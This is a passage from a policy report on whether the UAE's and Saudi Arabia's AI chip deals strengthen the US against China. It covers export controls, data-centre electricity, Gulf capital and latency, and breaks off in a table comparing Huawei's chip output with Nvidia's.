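# The UAE and Saudi Arabia as US partners in the AI competition with China

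## Background: the states, their AI companies and the US chip controls

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Persian Gulf. Both are US security partners and trade heavily with China. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let them buy advanced American AI chips, and the Emirati company G42 announced a data-centre campus larger than any other AI project then planned. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Washington hopes these partnerships will lead the Gulf to build its digital infrastructure on US rather than Chinese technology, provide a market for US chips and cloud services, and bring Gulf capital into American-led AI. Critics say Washington is handing a strategic industry to governments whose interests only partly match its own.

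The dispute is over two questions. The first is how much the two states' electricity, money and location add to what the United States could do without them in its competition with China. The second is whether Washington can rely on them to keep the chips out of Chinese hands and to hold to the bargain when it becomes a burden. Each question needs its own answer, but the first affects how much the second matters. Unreliability would do little harm if the Gulf adds little, but even a small chance of a rupture would be a serious risk if a large share of American computing power ends up there.

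### Chips and data centres

Training an AI model takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, and each answer it gives takes more. Most of these operations can run in parallel, but ordinary processors are slow at them, so the work needs chips built for parallel calculation. Nvidia, a Californian company, is the dominant designer of such chips. Verdict, a British business and technology site, described it in 2023 as having cornered the market. Its best-known rival, AMD, is also American.

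Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but US export law still covers them because its "foreign direct product rule" applies to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it revised its regulations in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. China's Huawei also makes AI chips, but in mid-2025 Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* still treated the United States as the only country able to supply high-end ones at scale.

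The field calls this computing power "compute". Counting chips is the simplest way to measure it, but this can mislead because each generation is more powerful than the last. Analysts therefore often convert chip counts to H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) puts one of Nvidia's later GB200 chips at about 2.5 H100s. It cites the largest AI data centre in the world at that time, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and reportedly held around 200,000 H100s. A chip lasts three to five years, so a buyer who wants to stay in the business must keep buying new ones.

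A data centre is a building full of such chips, with wiring that lets them work together, a cooling system and a very large supply of electricity. Electricity is usually the hardest of these to secure, and developers state the size of their sites in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, rather than in floor space. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* estimates that a 5 GW site could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That works out at two kilowatts a chip with everything included, or half a million chips per gigawatt. This is only a rule of thumb, since power draw changes from one generation of chips to the next.

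One company can own a chip, another can run the building that houses it, and a third can use it from another continent. American companies may therefore own and use a chip in Abu Dhabi and run the building it sits in, or Emirati companies may do the same with a chip in the United States. Much of the argument about the Gulf deals depends on which arrangement applies, and the announced number of chips does not show this.

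### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of sensitive technology, and the Commerce Department exercises that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The agency's list of controlled items has specific entries for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. Whether a seller needs a licence for a listed item depends on where it is going, who will use it and what for.

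US export rules sort destinations into lettered country groups. Group A:5 contains NATO members and other close allies. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, and the UAE was too until July 2026, as BIS explains in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). When Washington extended its controls on AI chips beyond China, it reused these existing groups, so a list drawn up to address missile technology came to determine who in the Gulf could buy AI chips.

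A company that needs a licence, such as Nvidia, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the buyer and the end users. BIS consults other departments, then approves or refuses, and it can attach conditions to an approval. For example, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), as filed at the Federal Register, requires buyers of certain chips for China to screen their customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and those whose parent companies are headquartered there.

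The same regulations apply after delivery. They cover re-export to another country and transfer to a new holder within the same country, so a firm in Abu Dhabi cannot simply pass its licensed chips to a neighbour. Renting is harder to control, because a Chinese customer can use an Emirati chip over a network without taking delivery of it. BIS moved against large-scale renting of this kind only in November 2026, with a rule on foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

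### The companies and the people behind them

The central figure in the UAE is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, Mohamed bin Zayed. He controls G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the chip deals. G42 builds data centres and AI products and had about 20,000 staff in late 2025, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, after G42 sold its Chinese holdings and cut ties with Huawei. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a future Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

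Core42 is G42's cloud-computing subsidiary. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the US decision to ease exports to the UAE (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded the investment company MGX in 2024 to fund AI and other advanced technology. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family.

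Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE and has a simpler structure. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, an AI company launched in May 2025, just before Trump's visit. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chairs the fund, and Tareq Amin runs the company. Before Humain, several bodies shared the work, including the Saudi Data & AI Authority and the digital arm of the oil company Aramco.

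AGSI's analysis described the Saudi strategy as somewhat more modest than the Emirati one and aimed mainly at domestic uses. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, has a university devoted to AI and in September 2025 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Saudi Arabia's Humain began with an Arabic chatbot and a plan to open data centres with US chips in early 2026. The gap in ambition may have been narrowing even then. Still, "the Gulf" in American debates very often means Abu Dhabi, and evidence about one state does not necessarily apply to the other.

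The line between AI company and state is unclear in both countries. When American officials negotiate with G42 about the security of its chips, they are dealing with a firm that the UAE's national security adviser controls. His control can make promises easier to enforce, because he has the authority to see that they are kept, but it also makes the company a poor check on the government.

### US policy from 2023 to May 2025

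The US began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing that the government now also required licences to export some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries in Middle East* noted that the filing did not make clear which countries. AMD received a letter with similar restrictions, according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Business' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD* (2023). Verdict linked the restrictions to talks between China and the UAE about working together on AI.

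A general regulation followed on 17 November 2023. It required a licence to export advanced chips to the D:4 countries, which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, or to sell them to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. BIS later had to restate the rule on subsidiaries, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other affected destinations had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. BIS could still license sales to the Gulf, though people sometimes call the 2023 measure a ban, as Just Security's article does.

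On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the earlier controls as a simple line around China and a few other countries. The new rule covered the whole world in three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies, capped chip imports for about 120 countries and barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia.

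The UAE and Saudi Arabia fell into the middle tier, where a buyer had several ways to obtain chips:

- Small orders, of up to about 1,700 chips, needed no licence.
- Ordinary larger orders counted against a national cap for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) works it out at roughly 50,000 H100s per country, or up to twice that if the government aligned its own export controls with Washington's.
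- A foreign company that met strict security standards could buy up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027.
- A trusted US company could place up to 7 percent of its total compute in any one of these countries.

The last two routes mattered most for the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that 320,000 H100 equivalents would have left a company about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind the frontier by 2027. They add that the 7 percent allowance would probably have exceeded that number for the largest US companies. Together, these routes could have brought many hundreds of thousands of chips to the region. The Diffusion Rule would therefore have allowed compute in the Gulf but divided it among several owners, with American companies holding a good part of it, and kept any single Gulf company somewhat behind the frontier.

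The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration complained that the rule burdened US companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and it promised a replacement. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the regulations. BIS had stopped applying it but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

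The 2023 licence requirement, however, stayed in force. From May 2025 the UAE and Saudi Arabia faced no cap on the number of chips they could buy, but Washington had to approve each large sale. No published formula set how many chips a country could buy or what it had to offer in return. The administration could therefore use chips as leverage in negotiations, and it first did so in the Gulf.

### The agreements of May 2025

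Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that week. Accounts of the trip tend to group together things that differ quite a lot in status.

The firmest item is the US and UAE governments' framework for cooperation on AI. BIS cites it in the Federal Register as the basis for its later decision to ease exports, but does not give a number of chips there. The chip sales to Saudi Arabia were part of a wider package that the two sides valued at $600 billion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advise caution about such totals, which often include projects already under way and tend to turn out smaller when examined.

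G42 and US partners plan to build a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first 1 GW cluster, Stargate UAE, is named after OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States and brings together G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In late October 2026, EconoTimes still reported that the cluster's first 200 megawatts were due to operate before the end of the year. In Saudi Arabia, Humain announced a first purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips and further deals with AMD and Amazon's cloud business.

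The most quoted figure, that the UAE was to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, has the weakest support. Of these, 20 percent were to go to G42 and the rest to US companies with data centres in the country. Just Security's article attributes the figure to media reports, and Lawfare's calls the agreement preliminary. More than a year later, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) mentioned only a preliminary agreement on "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The figure of around 1 GW of compute for Saudi Arabia is similarly uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found the reporting on the Saudi deal less clear than that on the Emirati one, though company announcements pointed to hundreds of thousands of chips over five years.

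If the reported Emirati numbers are roughly right, G42's fifth would be 100,000 chips a year, or 250,000 H100 equivalents at 2.5 H100s per chip. G42 would then pass the Diffusion Rule's company limit of 320,000 in its second year. It would also pass the level of around 400,000 over two years at which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judge that a Gulf company is on track to build frontier-scale data centres. Because the quota counts chips rather than computing power, it would allow more computing power each year as chips improve. The first Saudi order, for 18,000 chips, comes to only about 45,000 H100 equivalents on the same conversion, which would have fitted under the national cap that the administration had just scrapped.

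Supporters of the deal point out that American companies would get four times as many of the chips going to the UAE as G42. How reassuring that is depends on terms that had not been published when the deals were announced. Just Security's article lists many of them, including who could use the data centres remotely, what security information Washington would receive and what penalties it could impose. One possibility was that G42 would own the entire campus and rent most of it to American companies, which would then be using chips held by an Emirati company. The project is so large that one unnamed US official suggested the most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the UAE rather than the US.

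The deals then stalled for months while the export licences did not come. The main events since the summer of 2025 are these:

- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which favours AI exports to allies and partners.
- **October 2025:** BIS reportedly licenses Nvidia's first exports under the deal, to US customers in the UAE.
- **November 2025:** The Commerce Department approves chip sales directly to G42 and Humain.
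- **15 January 2026:** BIS publishes new terms for licensing certain AI chips to China.
- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel begin the strikes that open the Iran war.
- **10 July 2026:** BIS frees the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies from chip licences in the UAE.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win the midterm elections to Congress.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS's rule on remote access by Chinese companies takes effect.
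- **6 April 2027:** The approval of G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS acts to extend it.

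## What the Gulf adds to American AI: electricity, money and location

The case for building American AI in the Gulf is that US companies want more data centres than they can find electricity and money for, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia can supply both quickly. The data centres there would run on American chips and mostly serve American companies, so they would strengthen the United States against China. If each of these claims is right, the Gulf deals let the United States add computing capacity faster than it could at home.

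In the week of the May 2025 agreements, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) wrote *AI Arrives In The Middle East* for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and data centres. They argued that US data-centre grids were reaching their physical limits and that Europe had missed its chance to help because of power shortages and slow permits. They expected the Middle East to have more than 6 GW of data centres running by 2030.

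A year later, after Iranian drones had hit Amazon's data centres in the region, Mohammed Soliman argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that the Gulf had kept its three basic advantages of capital, energy and geography. He put the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 GW. That range overstates what the UAE and Saudi Arabia have planned, since the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's target of 1.9 GW by 2030 make up 6.9 GW of it. Soliman works at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that publishes a list of its donors and says it keeps sole editorial control.

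### Electricity

The United States has plenty of electricity in total. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, calculated that 30 GW is about 5 percent of the average load on the US grid and 2.5 percent of the load on China's. By that measure, the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus would add less than 1 percent to American demand if it were built in the US. In the UAE, it could use as much power as a quarter of current national demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE therefore does not have enough idle power for the campus and will presumably have to build much of the capacity it needs. Patel and colleagues expected a mix of solar, gas and nuclear.

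American developers lack power where and when they need it. A new data centre may have to wait for a grid connection, a transmission line or a permit, and a different body may control each one. A Gulf monarchy that controls the land, the fuel and the utility can in principle arrange all three at once, which would make speed the Gulf's advantage.

So far the record on speed is good but not exceptional. Builders started clearing land for the first two Stargate UAE buildings in Abu Dhabi on 9 June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects that both will be working in December 2026, after about 18 months. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, fell more than a year behind schedule. The largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and some American ones have been built faster than Stargate UAE. Epoch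 AI's timeline of the largest sites shows that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 had no working chips at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100 equivalents by mid-October. That is slightly more than the first phase of Stargate UAE will hold.

The grid has not stopped American companies from building on a very large scale either. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), three US sites each had more than 800 megawatts (MW) of computing hardware in operation in November 2026. The five largest projects on its list of planned sites are all American and should be finished in 2027 or 2028. They total 9.1 GW, about as much as everything the three Gulf states have planned. Epoch's figures cover only the power for computing hardware, and cooling and other losses would typically add 20 to 40 percent.

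The United States is adding capacity at home faster than the Gulf is, so Gulf electricity supplements American growth but is not required for it. However, a list of sites under construction does not prove that electricity is easy to get in the United States, because it leaves out projects that never found a grid connection. There might be more American compute if connections came faster.

Supporters also say that Gulf power is cheap. Soliman calls it the cheapest and most abundant on the planet, though he gives no price. But cheaper power saves little compared with the cost of building a data center. A gigawatt of hardware running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a saving of one cent per kilowatt-hour is worth about $88 million a year, or $440 million over five years, the long end of a chip's working life. Epoch puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $37.9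 billion. Even power five cents cheaper would save only about 6 percent of that sum over five years, less than a developer would pay to open a year earlier.

### What 500,000 chips a year amounts to

The UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would run until 2027, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), though its status is uncertain. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, a year's quota would be equivalent to 1.25 million H100s.

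At two kilowatts per chip, a year's quota needs one gigawatt, and five years of quotas would fill the 5 GW campus. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) uses the same ratio. G42's fifth of the quota, or 250,000 H100 equivalents a year, would draw 200 MW. Epoch independently estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will hold 253,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly one year of G42's share.

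The table compares these numbers with those for the largest American sites. The power figures for the American sites are Epoch's estimates for November 2026, and the H100 equivalents are its projections for dates between June and November.

| Site or plan | Position in late 2026 | Power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Running | 1,037 MW | 820,000 |
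| Colossus 2 (Musk's SpaceXAI) | Running | 946 MW | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Running | 824 MW | 1.0 million |
| One year of the reported UAE quota | Preliminary agreement | about 1,000 MW | 1.25 million |
| G42's fifth of that quota | Preliminary agreement | about 200 MW | 250,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Built, not yet running | 200 MW | 253,000 |
| Humain's October 2026 plan | Starting | up to 84 MW | about 67,500 |

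A full year of the quota would thus equal one of the largest American sites, and G42's share would be about a quarter of one. When the deal was announced in May 2025, the largest site in the world held about 200,000 H100 equivalents, so a single year of G42's share would have exceeded that. Epoch finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A quota fixed in chips cannot keep up with that growth, even though each new generation of chips is more powerful.

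Epoch expects Stargate UAE to reach 2.0 million H100 equivalents at one gigawatt, eight times the computing power of the first phase for five times the electricity, because the chips will be better. Better chips probably also explain why Fortune put G42's purchases over the life of the deal at 1 to 1.5 million H100 equivalents, when three years at the current conversion would give only 750,000. But Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, nearly twice as many as the Emirati cluster. On those numbers, the unnamed US official was probably wrong to think the most powerful training site of 2029 might be in the UAE.

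The Gulf looks even smaller against the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess of 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. One year of the full quota would be about 8 percent of that, and the first phase of Stargate UAE would be 1.6 percent. Both shares will have fallen since, because the total has kept growing.

### What is planned and what is running

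On 18 November 2026 Epoch still listed Stargate UAE's operating power as zero. In early December Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds its data centres, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines before customers use them. Khazna was also about to hand over the delayed 100 MW site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The two Stargate buildings account for only 4 percent of the planned capacity of the campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented as the largest of its kind outside the United States.

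The rest of the first gigawatt may come later than January 2028, Epoch's median date for it. Epoch based that estimate on a satellite image from November 2025 and assumed that work on eight more buildings began in the following months. But a year after the image, Khazna was only preparing for the next phase. If the remaining buildings take 18 months, as the first two did, the full gigawatt will not be running before the middle of 2028. The other four gigawatts are even less certain, because Emirati officials are redesigning the project after the Iranian attacks and will probably spread it over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says that work is going as planned.

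Fewer chips have also arrived than the headlines suggested. The first export licences under the deal, granted in October 2025, covered only American companies with data centres in the UAE, not G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Microsoft, which plans to invest $15.2 billion in the country by 2030, already had licences for computing power equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, as Combs (2025) reported in *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs*. G42 won approval for about 35,000 chips that November. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) describes these as enough to deliver the first phase of the campus, but by the two-kilowatt rule they would use only about 70 MW, a third of what the two new buildings can supply. American partners may bring the rest, and since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy more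 without a licence.

The gap between plans and reality is wider in Saudi Arabia. On 19 November 2025 Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 the same day. Eleven months later Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, it starts in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from the middle of 2027. The programme is under 5 percent of the 600,000 chips and under 5 percent of the 1.9 GW that Humain wants by 2030. It allows about three kilowatts per chip, so it may use newer and more powerful chips than the GB200, in which case the table's figure of 67,500 H100 equivalents is too low.

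Humain's cloud service already rents out recent Nvidia chips, and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce is among its users. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* gives the service's target as roughly 35 MW by mid-2027. Another 50 MW of the October programme is for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Those two uses would account for nearly all of the 84 MW.

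Humain has announced much more besides:

- a zone with Amazon's cloud business for up to 150,000 AI chips, in Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025);
- a joint venture with AMD and Cisco for up to 250 MW starting in 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030, and a separate 250 MW site with the cloud company Together AI, both in Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*;
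- a 500 MW data centre with Musk's xAI, which Hancock mentions.

These figures can't simply be added up, because the xAI site will use Nvidia chips and may be part of the 500 MW of Nvidia systems that Humain had already announced. Several are also stated as "up to" an amount, which does not commit anyone to a minimum. In rough terms, as of late 2026 Saudi Arabia has tens of megawatts in operation or close to it, the UAE has a few hundred about to start, and both have gigawatts that are only planned.

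### Money

Patel and colleagues think Gulf capital matters because data-centre projects have become too large for even the richest technology companies to fund alone, and because the smaller firms that rent out AI chips have weak credit, so a rise in interest rates can end their projects. State funds can accept lower returns and wait longer for them. Soliman goes further, saying that no other class of investor is investing $30 to $50 billion at a time in a single gigawatt.

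That is hard to reconcile with what Americans have built. Amazon, Oracle and Musk's company own the three largest running sites, which together exceed 2.8 GW. Epoch estimated that a site typically cost $29 billion per gigawatt in late 2025, and that total investment in AI data centres could pass $300 billion by the end of that year. Patel and colleagues themselves name Apollo, Blackstone and Brookfield among the outside financiers. Gulf money makes capital cheaper and easier to find, especially for weaker borrowers, but American AI does not depend on it.

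Some of the Gulf's money is already invested in the United States. By May 2025 G42's subsidiary Core42 was running a 10 MW data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and had a 70 MW campus in upstate New York. Epoch lists G42 and Anthropic as the users of Lake Mariner, a site in upstate New York, and counts about 110,000 H100 equivalents there at the end of May 2026, when Stargate UAE had none. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, has put money into the Stargate venture in America. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites as part of its deal for chips, according to The Straits Times. Mubadala owns 82 percent of GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer that supplies the Pentagon.

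Gulf investment in American data centres is the easier part of the exchange for Washington. The chips in a Texas data centre with an Emirati investor stay under US jurisdiction and out of range of Iranian drones. If the United States could get Gulf capital without placing AI campuses in the Gulf, it would get much of the benefit with less risk. But the Gulf governments want computing capacity at home, and investment is part of what they offer in return.

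The size of the offer is the weakest part of the case. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Tom's Hardware links this pledge to the chip agreement and reports that each side should match the other's contributions dollar for dollar. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, from a country whose annual output is a little over $500 billion. If the UAE built the entire 5 GW campus at Epoch's price for the first gigawatt and invested the same amount in American data centres, the United States would receive about $190 billion, or 14 percent of the pledge. The remaining $1.2 trillion would have to come from investment in other industries or from relabelling investments that Emirati funds already hold.

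Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that announced investment totals often include projects already under way. Core42's Texas site and the GlobalFoundries stake, for example, are real Emirati investments in American technology, but neither would be new money if a later total included it.

Another problem with the $600 billion Saudi package is that it counts money going in both directions. Patel and colleagues put its technology portion at more than $80 billion. That includes $14 billion from Oracle, plus spending by Google, Salesforce, AMD and Uber, on projects that serve both countries. The one large Saudi commitment they name for American data centres is $20 billion from the developer DataVolt. That is at most a quarter of the technology portion and about 3 percent of the full package.

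There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of either pledge has been spent. The conditions for spending have also got worse. Al-Monitor's *Gulf's $3 trillion US investment drive faces post-midterm Trump reckoning* (2026) describes Gulf governments absorbing billions of dollars in war damage while the president they made the pledges to has lost both chambers of Congress. The safest course is to count identifiable data centres and shareholdings and give little weight to the trillions pledged.

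### Distance and delay

The argument from location is about latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. Soliman compares the Gulf, about 2,000 kilometres from Mumbai, with Virginia, about 13,000 kilometres away. He estimates the round trip to users in South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. These figures are plausible, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a minimum of 20 milliseconds for the shorter round trip and 130 for the longer one.

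The difference in latency matters in spoken conversation, where a person may notice an extra 150 milliseconds, and when a program sends many short requests one after another, because the delays add up. It hardly matters for a written answer that takes several seconds to produce, and it doesn't affect training, which can happen anywhere. Soliman expects the balance of AI work to shift from training models to running them for billions of users, so he thinks latency will matter more over time.

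Other places are also close to those users. A data centre in India would serve Indians faster than one in Abu Dhabi. Southeast Asia is another alternative, and the builders there are further along. Epoch counts about 280,000 H100 equivalents at a site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, in April 2026, more than the first phase of Stargate UAE will have. The Gulf's location looks strongest for serving the Gulf itself, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean, which have fewer large sites nearby. Location is therefore a good reason for American companies to have some capacity in the region, but it does not justify five gigawatts in one country.

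### Whether the compute strengthens the American side

Even cheap and well-placed compute helps the United States only if Americans use it or profit from it. Under the reported terms, American companies would receive 80 percent of the chips going to the UAE. But Epoch thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the first cluster, with OpenAI as the user. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Such work earns money for OpenAI and Oracle and ties the UAE to American systems, but chips running models for Emirati ministries are not available at the same time for training a new frontier model.

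Whether the deals add compute depends on where the chips would otherwise have gone. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre does not get, and the deal only moves compute abroad. If chips would otherwise sit in warehouses for lack of electricity, sending them to the Gulf increases the compute in use. Patel and colleagues hold that the deals increase the compute available to American companies, but the public evidence is not enough to establish this. Epoch estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with the 16 million in operation. This gap is not evidence of an electricity shortage, because Epoch calculates it by assuming that every chip takes three months to go from sale to use.

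The pace of American construction suggests that many of the Gulf's chips would otherwise have been installed in the United States, perhaps some months later or at a higher price. If so, the Gulf's contribution in the next two years is to bring a few percent of the world's compute online somewhat sooner. That contribution could become much larger after 2028 if the planned gigawatts of capacity are built and American grids fall further behind demand.

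## Would China supply the Gulf if the United States did not?

Even if Gulf data centres add little to American computing power, the United States might still want to sell chips there to stop China from doing so. The Trump administration has relied heavily on this reasoning, often called the backfill argument because its premise is that China would fill any gap the United States leaves.

The main proponent of the view that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency when Washington struck the Gulf deals. A week after Trump's trip, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, Sacks warned that rejecting the Gulf states would push them towards China and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", after China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.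 On 6 October 2025 he told Bloomberg Television, in an interview posted on Dailymotion, that Trump's policy "boxes out China from the Middle East". He proposed to measure success by market share. The United States would have won if American technology had about 80 percent of the world market in five years. It would have lost, as he thinks it did with 5G mobile networks, if Huawei's chips and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek had that share.

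The argument depends on four claims:

- Gulf states that could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones.
- China could deliver enough chips of good enough quality.
- Chinese chips in the Gulf would harm US interests.
- American sales keep Chinese technology out.

### What the Gulf did when American chips were scarce

Between August 2023 and May 2025, when Washington was restricting chip sales to the Gulf states, G42 cut its ties with Huawei and took Microsoft's investment. This suggests that scarcity did not drive the Gulf states to China. But G42 had good reason to expect American chips in return, so its choice is weak evidence of what would have happened if Washington had refused to sell any.

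The summer of 2025 offers a slightly better test. Washington had announced the Gulf deals but had not approved the shipments, and Huawei approached buyers in both countries. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) describes offers of a few thousand Ascend 910Bs, an older Huawei AI chip. Potential Emirati buyers, including the country's AI university, showed no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open, and one anonymous source described talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority as advanced. No confirmed sale followed. The best evidence that a Gulf government would turn to Huawei is that single account of the Saudi talks.

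A buyer of Huawei chips also takes a legal risk. The US Commerce Department says that using several Ascend models without approval may bring penalties, because Huawei makes them with American technology. That threat matters much more to a government that is waiting for Nvidia chips than to one that has no hope of getting any. So Sacks is probably right that a complete and lasting US refusal to supply the Gulf would make its governments more likely to buy Chinese chips.

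The alternative to the 2025 deals was to sell the Gulf somewhat fewer chips, more slowly and on stricter terms, not to refuse sales entirely. Even the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have let large numbers of chips into the region. A Gulf government facing slower, stricter sales would still have had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

### What Huawei can deliver

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider, because Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, has only about half the computing power of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Measured by total computing power, Huawei's production is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip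 Deficit* also puts the figure at 4 percent for 2026, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips.

The table compares Huawei's production with Gulf demand. It converts American chips to H100 equivalents at the same rate as before and counts each chip in Huawei's bid to Egypt as half an H100.

| Quantity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |
| One year of the reported UAE quota | 1.25 million |
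| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| G42's fifth of the quota | 250,000 |
| US approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | about 175,000 |
| Huawei's bid to Egypt, August 2026 | about 1,000 |

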